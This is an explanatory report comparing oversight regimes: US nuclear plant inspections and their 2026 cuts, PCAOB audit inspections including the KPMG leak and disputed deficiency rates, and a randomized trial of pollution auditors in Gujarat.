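The rule is less useful for overseeing a company's leaders. Inspectors may examine any records that relate to the licence, but their everyday access is to the plant, and the executives may work in another city. A resident inspector would usually see only the effects of an executive's decision, such as a repeatedly postponed repair.

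### What residents check and what they leave to specialists

Resident inspectors work at the plant, so they are already there if the reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Their day often begins in the control room, where they review the operators' logs and the problems that staff reported overnight. They also spend part of the week on samples that the NRC's inspection procedures require. According to King (2026), *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, inspectors until this year had to check fire protection in 16 to 24 samples, or about one every two or three weeks. They also had to take 12 to 22 samples of how the plant manages risk while equipment is out of service for maintenance. On other days a resident might check that each valve and switch in a safety system is in the right position, watch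 a pump test, or question the engineers' conclusion that a worn part can still do its job.

Inspection procedures set the subjects and the number of samples, and the inspector picks which rooms, pumps and jobs to check. Managers therefore know that someone will look at fire protection this month, but not where. A SOC 2 auditor also picks samples, but only from the system that management has chosen to include in the audit.

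The regional specialists examine fewer things in more depth. Their largest visit has been a comprehensive engineering inspection, which took a team of six or seven about 490 hours once every four years, with three narrower engineering inspections of 210 hours each in between. These teams look for hidden design flaws, such as a calculation that overstates how much heat a cooling system can remove. Other specialists examine radiation protection, emergency planning, reactor operator retraining, and security. A resident inspector would struggle to find time to redo a cooling calculation, but may know about everyday problems that a visiting engineer probably wouldn't, such as a valve that has been sticking since the spring.

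King reports that over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure that covers how well plants identify and fix their own problems, more than under any other procedure. Twelve of these were rated above the lowest grade of seriousness, and none of the twelve came from the team that visited every two years for this purpose. According to King, resident and regional inspectors are more likely to find such problems in their routine work. That is a fair argument for daily presence, though it applies less to design flaws, which a daily walk through the plant would not reveal.

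### How a finding leads to more inspection

Since April 2000, the NRC has organised this work under the Reactor Oversight Process. It replaced an assessment scheme that people inside and outside the agency considered inconsistent and highly subjective. The process divides safe operation into seven "cornerstones":

- initiating events: preventing upsets that would challenge the safety systems
- mitigating systems: making sure that those systems work in an accident
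- barrier integrity: keeping the fuel cladding, the cooling system and the containment building sound
- emergency preparedness
- occupational radiation safety
- public radiation safety
- physical protection: securing the plant against sabotage and unauthorised entry

Inspectors carry out each cornerstone's baseline procedures at every plant, however well it performs. Companies also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Bank examiners write a new scope memorandum for each examination, whereas the NRC starts from a fixed minimum and adds to it.

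In a hypothetical case, a resident inspector tracing the cooling lines of an emergency diesel generator finds a valve almost shut. The generator is meant to power the plant's pumps if the outside electricity supply fails, but it would have overheated with the valve in that position. Maintenance workers had left it that way three weeks earlier.

The plant must reopen the valve at once, whatever the NRC later decides about the finding. The inspector then asks whether the company failed to meet a requirement that it could reasonably have met, and whether the failure is "more than minor". If so, the finding goes to the cornerstone for mitigating systems, and a set of screening questions determines whether it needs a detailed risk calculation. Here it does, because the generator was unavailable for so long. An NRC analyst estimates how much the error added to the yearly chance of damage to the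 reactor core, and the result gives the finding its colour:

| Colour | Safety significance | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose that losing the generator for a whole year would raise the chance of core damage by 5 in 100,000. Three weeks is about 6 percent of a year, so the added risk is roughly 3 in a million and the finding is White. Findings about emergency planning or security are hard to grade with this calculation, so the NRC uses other criteria for them. The company can contest a preliminary White finding before the NRC makes it final.

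The NRC then enters the colour in the Action Matrix, a table with five columns of increasingly heavy oversight. A plant with nothing above Green stays in the first column and gets only the baseline inspections. One White finding moves it to the second, and the NRC sends inspectors to check that the company has found the cause of the error and corrected it. A Yellow finding normally moves it to the third, which brings a broader inspection, and a Red finding to the fourth, where a large team examines how the company runs the plant. In the fifth column, the NRC does not permit the plant to operate.

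Federal Reserve supervisors had no such matrix when deciding how hard to press Silicon Valley Bank. The matrix makes it harder for a regulator to record a serious weakness and then fail to act on it, but it doesn't help when inspectors miss a weakness or grade it too low.

### Saboteurs, executives and employees who object

The NRC requires plants to withstand a "design basis threat", a defined attack whose exact size is secret. Under section 73.1 of its regulations, this threat includes a violent assault from outside, with or without help from someone who works at the plant, as well as vehicle bombs, cyber attacks and an insider acting alone. Section 73.55 requires an insider mitigation programme, which combines checks on people with physical and computer security so that one disloyal employee cannot easily cause a disaster.

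The checks on people are stricter than most companies would consider. Under section 73.56, anyone entering the protected parts of a plant unescorted must first pass a psychological assessment and a review of their identity, employment, credit, criminal record and reputation. Supervisors and colleagues must then report worrying behaviour. A manager must reapprove the list of people with access to the most sensitive areas at least every 31 days. Separate rules require drug and alcohol testing.

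These rules depend on a person's access and duties, not rank. A chief executive needs the same clearance as an electrician to walk around the reactor building unescorted, but generally needs none if they stay at headquarters, unless their job includes the ability to affect the plant's safety or security systems electronically. The rules are not designed to catch an executive who gives a bad order by telephone.

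Section 50.5, the rule on deliberate misconduct, applies to any employee of a licensee, including senior officers. An employee may not knowingly cause the company to violate an NRC requirement or a condition of its licence, or knowingly give the NRC materially false or incomplete information. The NRC can bar an offender from licensed work without showing that the company lost money or that the offender gained any, which makes the rule easier to use against a powerful person than the banking rule on removing officers. It is less clear whether the rule covers an executive employed only by a parent company. Breaking a purely internal policy does not violate the rule, although plants must follow many of their own procedures as a condition of the licence.

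Under Section 50.7, a licensee may not punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation to the NRC or to the company, or for refusing to take part in something unlawful. An employee who is punished can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor. Resident inspectors also check whether staff feel free to raise safety concerns, and King notes that a regional administrator can order a closer inspection if those checks or employees' allegations suggest that they do not. An engineer told by a vice-president to falsify a test therefore has legal protection and an inspector with a private office on the same site, but the falsification will come to light only if somebody speaks up or an inspector notices it.

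Some of this may change because the NRC (2026) proposed in June to replace many of its detailed security and fitness-for-duty requirements with performance standards. It issued draft guides on insider mitigation and access authorisation the same day.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling to protect the core.

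The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. They could not see the lid while the reactor was running, but boric acid kept clogging air coolers inside the containment building, and rust kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors. GAO concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of such signs without recognising how serious they were. NRC staff were also less inclined to ask awkward questions because the agency considered Davis-Besse a good performer.

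NRC headquarters also had a chance to catch the problem. In 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar parts, its staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had agreed largely to spare the company expense. The company had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years. It paid $28 million in 2006 to settle a criminal case. Juries later convicted an engineering manager and a systems engineer, and no senior executive went to prison.

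The access rule was in force throughout, and a resident inspector could have asked to see the lid at any refuelling shutdown, when workers can get near it. The inspectors lacked a reason to doubt the company's account, or perhaps the time to act on the reasons they had. We can't tell from one failure how many others residents have prevented, but it shows that an inspector with a right to go anywhere can still end up relying on management's account.

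### The 2026 cuts

In March and April 2026, the commissioners approved what King calls the most substantial change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The NRC gives the overall effect as 38 percent fewer baseline inspection hours. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, describes this as a cut in safety inspection, separate from a 50 percent cut in security, in Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. King's figures for a typical site with two reactors settle the matter, because they include security in the total:

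| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The old total was roughly one person's working year. Without security, the reduction would be about 37 percent instead of 38, so the disagreement barely changes the figure. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* likewise includes the security proposals in the 38 percent, along with changes made in 2025, when inspectors began aiming for the minimum number of samples instead of an average number.

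The 38 percent cut is for the staff's plan, which the commissioners changed. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memorandum that records their decision, schedules the new 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, which removes about another 117 hours a year. The commissioners also kept a smaller version of a team inspection that the staff wanted to abolish, which adds some hours back. The final cut is therefore probably somewhat more than 38 percent. For security alone, the staff estimated a cut of 41 to 48 percent, depending on who writes the scenarios for mock attacks, and the NRC rounds this to "about half".

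The NRC mainly argues that plants have become safer. King reports that events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years, and the average number of findings above Green per year has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. He concedes that part of the fall in findings came from revised security thresholds, and that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours a given level of safety requires. The trends also cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the inspections.

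In the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) quotes an NRC employee defending the inspections: "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, told Nilsen that the Fukushima disaster in Japan followed years of collusion between regulator and company, including self-inspections that overlooked problems. The comparison is a bit strong, because the NRC is keeping its resident inspectors and every subject on its inspection list. The NRC staff list more specific drawbacks. King writes that without the large engineering teams, "some latent issues may be missed", and that with fewer inspections the NRC may be slower to notice the first signs of decline. Davis-Besse suggests that the risk of missing latent issues is real, since resident inspectors were present there and the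 problem needed a specialist to spot it.

Inspectors will also record fewer of the problems they find. In most cornerstones, a finding now counts as more than minor only if it had some actual effect. In the invented case, the nearly closed valve had disabled the generator, so it would still count. If the valve had been only slightly out of position and the generator could still run, but with less margin, the plant would have to correct the problem but the public inspection report would not list it as a finding. At least one official formally objected to the new threshold, and the NRC has not published the objection. According to Morgan Lewis, a White finding that the company discovers itself also no longer counts in the Action Matrix, which rewards companies for looking for problems, and several White findings no longer add up to move a plant from the second column to the third.

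The security changes reduce the checks on insiders in particular. The NRC is retiring eight of its eleven security procedures, including those on access authorisation, access control and fitness for duty. Inspections of access authorisation and fitness for duty already averaged only 8 hours a year each, according to King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*. Under the main replacement, regional inspectors take at least four samples a year from a list of eight subjects, so a plant's background checks could go a year or more without inspection. King acknowledges that some areas may no longer receive regular inspections. Resident inspectors have taken over checking daily security operations. The NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), the procedure that took effect on 1 July, allots 16 to 24 hours a year for this work.

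### Who plans the mock attack

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock adversary team attacks the plant with laser weapons while the plant's guards try to stop it from reaching enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown. This tests the whole defence at once, including things a document check would miss, such as whether guards can reach their positions in time.

The early results were poor. Lyman (2026), director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and that the attackers reached their goal at 27 of them, although the owners had strengthened their guard forces before the test. The NRC chose the attack scenarios from intelligence information, provided the mock attackers and hired former special forces soldiers as advisers. It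 closed the programme in the summer of 1998 after pressure from the industry. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the test teams, objected, and the NRC brought the programme back after the dispute reached the press.

The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself with the NRC watching. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman believes the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it politically impossible. In 2005, Congress required the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years, and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Plants have done much better since, but by Lyman's count about 5 to 10 percent still fail each year.

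Until 2026, the NRC chose the attack and developed the scenario. It still picks the attackers' target equipment, route and capabilities, but the plant's owner may now write the detailed scenario and the instructions for the people who control the exercise, subject to the NRC's approval. King expects most if not all owners to do so. The NRC takes 32 hours to review an owner's scenarios, compared with 96 hours to write its own. It is also evaluating a scoring method, developed by the industry, that would cap the difficulty of a scenario.

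The larger change comes after the current three-year cycle, when the NRC will move to observing one exercise that the owner conducts, according to Safford (2026), *Staff Requirements*, the 2 April memorandum that records the commissioners' decision. King's paper had instead recommended that the NRC run two exercises on each visit, because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. King says the current cycle began on 1 January 2026, so the switch to observing should begin in 2029, although Lyman and Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) both put it "by 2028". The staff's plan is due by June 2028.

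Jeremy Groom, who heads the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that owners will make the scenarios more realistic. "They know their facilities better than we do," he said, adding that the NRC will still choose the target. But owners also know where the defences are weak, and an owner who has to pay for any improvement has a reason to steer the attackers elsewhere. The NRC, which approves the scenarios, can catch an obviously easy one but is less likely to catch one that avoids a weakness only the owner knows about.

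Lyman considers the move to observing exercises legally dubious. The passage of the law that King quotes requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" and lets the agency decide which measures against conflicts of interest are necessary. The NRC could argue that observing an exercise is a way of evaluating it, but Congress passed the law after the industry had proposed a similar arrangement, which supports Lyman's view.

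The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" for exercise results. King said the labels encouraged a contest over who won, and that artificial features such as safety pauses could distort the outcome. A failed exercise used to produce a finding, though normally only a Green one. It will no longer do so by itself, and the annual report to Congress will no longer state how many plants failed. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but failed exercises and minor findings would be two of the first signs of a decline.

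## How does the US audit regulator choose and judge the audits it inspects?

A company listed on a US stock exchange must hire an outside firm to audit its accounts every year. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the independent directors on its audit committee choose the auditor and agree on the fee. This formally keeps the choice away from the chief executive, but the company still pays the auditor, and the auditor still wants to keep the client. The Act therefore also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and publishes much of what it finds.

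Congress created the PCAOB in response to the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Accounting firms at the time mostly reviewed one another, as firms that write SOC 2 reports still do. In his speech *In the Arena*, PCAOB board member George Botic told accounting academics that a congressional report had recommended an independent overseer in the 1970s and that the profession resisted it. At most two of the PCAOB's five board members may be certified public accountants. Listed companies and broker-dealers provide most of its funding through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects for money. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 audits.

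The PCAOB inspects audits, not the listed companies being audited. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors see only what the auditor kept on file and what the company has published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. If a finance director gave the auditor forged contracts, an inspector would find the same forgeries in the file and could only ask whether the auditor had done enough to check them. A bank examiner, by contrast, could question the finance director under oath.

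### From the selection to the published report

Under the Act (OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*), the regulator inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. The inspectors first choose which audits to review, and the firm has "no opportunity to limit or influence" their choice.

In the 2025 inspection of Ernst & Young (EY), inspectors reviewed 64 audits, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). EY is one of the Big Four, the firms that together audit about 80 percent of the US stock market by value. Inspectors chose 48 of the audits because of risks, such as client accounts that were hard to audit, and 12 at random so that no audit team could rule out being inspected. A separate team chose the other four to study particular topics, including work that EY sends to offshore service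 centres. Inspectors read only part of each audit, usually a difficult part. They looked at revenue in 42 of the 64 audits and at income taxes in five.

The inspectors then read the work papers, which are the auditor's record of its tests and conclusions, and interview the people who did the audit. PCAOB rules, as published by the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB), require the firm and its staff to hand over any record they hold and to answer questions. If the inspectors still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they describe it on a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing.

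One problem in the EY inspection concerned a technology company that the PCAOB calls Issuer C. The company had recorded no future tax on the profits of some foreign subsidiaries because it considered those profits permanently invested abroad. EY therefore needed evidence that the company had specific plans to reinvest them. Inspectors found that EY had asked management about the plans but had done nothing else to verify them, and had not tested any controls over them. The PCAOB recorded this as a Part I.A deficiency, which means that the firm issued its audit opinion without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

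The firm then receives a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to respond. The board can revise the draft, and it attaches the firm's response, minus any confidential passages, to the final report. Firms may not always use the chance to respond. At an event summarised in NACD Northern California's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member*, an audit committee chair told Botic that a firm has little incentive to argue with its own inspector. Botic answered that several people check each finding before it enters a report and that the board takes objections seriously.

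A firm that still disagrees has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC can reject a finding that is arbitrary and capricious or conflicts with the Act, which is hard for a firm to show. The SEC has 30 days to decide whether to hear the case and normally 75 more to rule, according to King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), an alert from a law firm that represents auditors in these disputes. Meanwhile, the PCAOB normally publishes the report with the disputed findings blacked out. Brasseur (2024) reported that KPMG's results for 2022 first appeared this way. King & Spalding infers from a change of wording on one reissued report that the auditor won its case. It also advises firms to ask the SEC to have the PCAOB delete any mention of a redaction, so that readers would never learn that a finding had existed.

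Part I of the report, which is public, covers the Part I.A deficiencies, other breaches of PCAOB rules, and possible breaches of independence rules. EY, for example, told inspectors about 105 possible independence breaches involving 62 audit clients, and 73 of these concerned investments in the clients.

Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality-control system, such as how it pays its partners, which clients it accepts and how it checks its own work. Inspectors also consider the "tone at the top", meaning whether the leaders' words and actions show that they care about good audits. They may interview those leaders and read a sample of partners' personnel files. This is the part of an inspection that comes closest to the people in charge of the firm, but the public may never see the result, because the Act keeps Part II private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction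 within 12 months. The board has then taken between four months and three years to decide whether the firm succeeded, according to published PCAOB staff slides. It sometimes publishes such criticisms, as in 2026, when it expanded an earlier report because the firm had not dealt with some of them in time (PCAOB, 2026).

### The KPMG leak

An auditor who knows which files the inspectors will open can improve those files and neglect the rest. After doing badly in its 2014 inspection, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee, in 2015. He brought confidential documents, including a list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. KPMG later hired a second PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, then leaked information about the selections for 2016 and 2017.

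KPMG received the 2016 list while it could still change the audit files. Auditors had 45 days after issuing an opinion to assemble their final files, and KPMG staff used this time to review audits on the list again and fix weaknesses that inspectors might notice. Investors had already received the opinions, so the extra work mainly improved KPMG's chances in the inspection. It also made the inspection a less useful guide to the audits that staff had not revisited.

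In early 2017, a KPMG partner learned that one of the firm's audits was on the new list and reported it. KPMG informed the authorities and dismissed several people, including the head of its US audit practice and David Middendorf, the partner responsible for audit quality nationwide. Federal prosecutors charged six people in 2018, including Middendorf. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams.

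The people who defeated the inspection included some of those in charge of KPMG's quality controls, so those controls were unlikely to stop them. An employee stopped them by speaking up. Two of the people charged had moved to KPMG from the PCAOB, where they had helped oversee the firm. A regulator that keeps its selections secret therefore has to consider that inspectors may leak them to firms they hope to join.

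### Testing for management override

An auditor of a listed company must assume that its executives might cheat, however honest they seem. The relevant PCAOB standard, AS 2401, is about fraud. Because managers can override controls in ways that are hard to predict, it requires three procedures:

- **Journal entries.** The auditor examines entries and late adjustments in the company's books for signs of fraud, such as a large entry at the end of a quarter by someone who rarely makes any. WorldCom's executives had their accountants use entries of this kind to disguise billions of dollars of running costs as investments.
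- **Estimates.** The auditor looks for bias in figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of customers who will not pay. This includes comparing last year's significant estimates with what actually happened.
- **Unusual transactions.** The auditor asks whether a significant transaction outside the normal course of business has a real commercial purpose.

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 has an equivalent rule that requires the reviewer, in every engagement, to look for shortcuts ordered by executives. Under SOC 2's criteria, a company should consider the potential for fraud when it assesses its risks, and the auditor checks that it does. The reference controls in ISO/IEC 27001 include separating conflicting duties, restricting administrator rights and keeping logs. Any of these measures could expose an executive who had ordered a shortcut. In a security version of the journal-entry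 test, the reviewer might check who requested each exception to the access rules in the past year.

It is harder to say how well the override tests work. Across EY's 2023, 2024 and 2025 inspections, the PCAOB cited auditing standards 188 times in Part I.A, but cited AS 2401 only once. EY's auditors may nearly always have done the tests properly, or inspectors may rarely have selected those tests for close reading. Inspectors may also cite a different standard when the underlying problem is an untested risk of fraud.

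### What the deficiency rates count

The usual measure of an audit firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. For the Big Four together, that share was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The counts below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) and the PCAOB's report on EY. The years are inspection years, and the inspections mostly cover the previous year's accounts.

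| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| All four | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

Inspectors found 30 fewer deficient audits in 2025 than in 2024, and EY accounts for half the difference. The other three firms' combined deficiency rate also fell, from 17 to 9 percent.

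Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so these rates don't represent the firms' audits in general. In 2024, 17 of EY's 18 deficient audits came from the 48 that inspectors had chosen for risk, and only one came from the other 16. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's trade body, notes that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That total matches the 256 audits of the Big Four plus those of the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. The trade body has an interest in playing down deficiencies, but its narrow point is fair. Most companies' accounts are roughly right, so an auditor who skips a test will usually miss no serious error.

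### Is the fall to 8 percent believable?

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, doubts it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he first rules out luck. He puts the odds of seeing a fall this large if nothing had really changed at about 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together and 1 in 6,000 for EY. A standard comparison of two proportions gives odds of the same order. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have fallen to between 14 and 17 percent, and he would have expected progress to slow as the rate approached zero.

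Kramer notes that in 2025 all four reports carried the same February date, and the PCAOB published them on 31 March. In 2026, the Deloitte and KPMG reports were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, and the PCAOB did not publish them until 13 August. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that one or more firms persuaded the new board to remove findings that the staff had proposed. He thinks it a little less likely that firms won a review at the SEC, because the PCAOB would normally have published redacted versions in the meantime, and none appeared. The board's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on requests for review, all used to work at EY. Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of any decision on EY.

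He admits that his theory involves "piling one speculation on top of another". The law keeps the draft reports and any appeals confidential, so the PCAOB and SEC might not be able to defend themselves even if they had a good answer.

The timing of other events is evidence against a late intervention. In September 2025, Botic, then acting chair, said the rates were coming down again (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). A week later, EY forecast that its own rate would be below 10 percent (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results*). The new chairman did not take office until February 2026. A rate below 10 percent means at most six of EY's 64 audits, and the final number was three. If EY based its forecast on the comments it had received by then, a friendly board could have removed only about three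 deficient audits from the report, while the total fell by 15 from the year before.

The 8 percent rate is also less unusual when compared with the longer record. Ho notes that the Big Four's combined rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, so the years Kramer uses for his trend were unusually bad. Deloitte's rate was 4 percent in 2020. Rates also fell in 2025 at BDO, from 60 to 34 percent, and at Grant Thornton, from 48 to 33 percent, which doesn't suggest special treatment for the four largest firms.

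EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Its assurance technology chief told CFO Dive that the firm had standardised its audits worldwide, cut unnecessary steps and trained people better. That could have helped, though the programme only began in 2024 and the inspected audits were mostly of accounts for that year. The investment also doesn't explain why EY's rivals improved at the same time. The closest the PCAOB has come to a reply is a staff report that found continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms, as described in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). The report came out in October, two months after the Big Four results, whereas in March 2025 the PCAOB had released a staff study on the same day as the results.

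The inspectors themselves may still have been more lenient in 2025, when Washington was already debating whether to abolish their employer. They chose the same mix of EY audits as the year before (48 for risk, 12 at random and four by topic), but they could have picked easier audits within that mix or accepted weaker answers to their comments. Canada offers only a loose comparison, because the Canadian firms are separate businesses and the regulator there counts findings differently. That regulator reported significant findings in 16 percent of the Big Four's files in 2025, up from 12 percent the year before, according to Wealth Professional's *'Big Four' audit firms face significant regulator findings in Canadian inspections*.

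Real improvement probably explains much of the fall, but the public record cannot show how much. Kramer points out that companies' audit committees could learn more by asking their auditor for the draft report, which the law allows the auditor to share, and comparing it with the published one. Academic studies of whether PCAOB inspections improve audits cover many more years and rely less on the inspectors' own scores.

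### A new board and a plan for different inspections

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB as an independent body, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced every board member except Botic, and in January 2026 it approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4 percent, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to change what inspectors spend their time on.

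Inspectors now mostly read individual audits. Logothetis wants them to look more at the firm's quality-control system, including its governance, culture and training. In Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*, he argues that poor training, thin staffing or leaders who do not care about quality can cause the same failures across many audits. Inspectors who review audits one at a time may find 18 bad ones without ever finding the cause.

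PCAOB staff have sketched how this might work in slides for an outside advisory council. The PCAOB (2026) published the slides in August with a warning that the board had not adopted them. Inspectors would first rate the risk at each firm, using factors such as its leaders' incentives, its whistleblower procedures and its past results. They would then inspect 10 to 25 audits at a lower-risk large firm and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one. They would add some audits chosen for particular risks and others to test key controls, so the total may not fall as far as those figures suggest. At the lower-risk firms, they could also rely partly on the firm's own tests of its controls and repeat only some of them, similar to the credit bank examiners give well-rated internal auditors. The staff also asked the council whether independent testing is necessary.

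The plan could bring inspectors closer to an audit firm's leaders, since quality control covers decisions about pay, staffing and discipline. But it would also make less of the inspectors' work public, because the Act keeps quality-control criticisms private at first, and time spent on quality control instead of audit files would go into the private part of the report. The staff would also replace the Part I.A category with a new scale of severity, making it difficult to tell whether the 8 percent lasted. The report would no longer include possible independence breaches that a firm discovers itself, like EY's 105.

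Inspectors could also become preoccupied with process, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, and mistake good procedures for good audits. Botic has asked whether cutting back on file reviews would sacrifice important benefits. Reading files would at least show whether the quality-control system had worked on a real client.

Part of the plan is already under way. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that on 2 November 2026 the SEC approved amendments to QC 1000, which requires firms to design a quality-control system and report on it to the PCAOB every year. Logothetis treats that standard as the foundation for the new inspections.

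### Delisting and access to China

The PCAOB's powers also cover foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China kept PCAOB inspectors away from audit firms in the mainland and Hong Kong, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. The PCAOB could have cancelled the firms' registration, but American law required the firms to cooperate and their own government would not let them.

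Congress changed the incentives with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If a foreign authority prevented the PCAOB from inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row (Congress later cut this to two), the SEC had to ban US trading in the company's shares. About 200 companies were at risk, including Alibaba and others that had raised money from American investors and whose interests Beijing could not easily ignore.

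In August 2022, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the PCAOB. It gave the PCAOB sole discretion to choose which firms and audits to inspect, access to complete, unredacted work papers, and the right to interview the staff who had done the audits. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. In December, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Its inspectors had reviewed eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and it later reported Part I.A deficiencies in seven of them.

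The threat of delisting works only on companies that would rather admit inspectors than leave the exchange. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited listing costs and low trading volumes, but leaving would also remove their audits from the PCAOB's jurisdiction.

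## Does it change the results when an outside body appoints the auditor or sends the inspector?

Powers like the PCAOB's are worth having only if they change how auditors and companies behave. The PCAOB's own deficiency rates can't show whether they do, because a lower rate may mean better audits or a more lenient regulator, as Kramer argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The most convincing test comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

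### Auditors drawn by lot in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor makes three one-day visits, measures the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator, which can close a factory or cut off its electricity. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the readings were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, although an honest audit of a textile factory cost about $800.

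Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they changed this system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to the private audits in two industrial regions, most of them textile works. For 2009 and 2010, a random 233 followed new rules and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. The new rules had four parts:

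- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
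- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those factories, the auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limits, but the back-checks found about 56 percent. At factories under the new rules, the auditors reported about 67 percent and the back-checks found about 62 percent. The gap was therefore 5 percentage points under the new rules, compared with 29 under the old ones, a reduction of about 80 percent.

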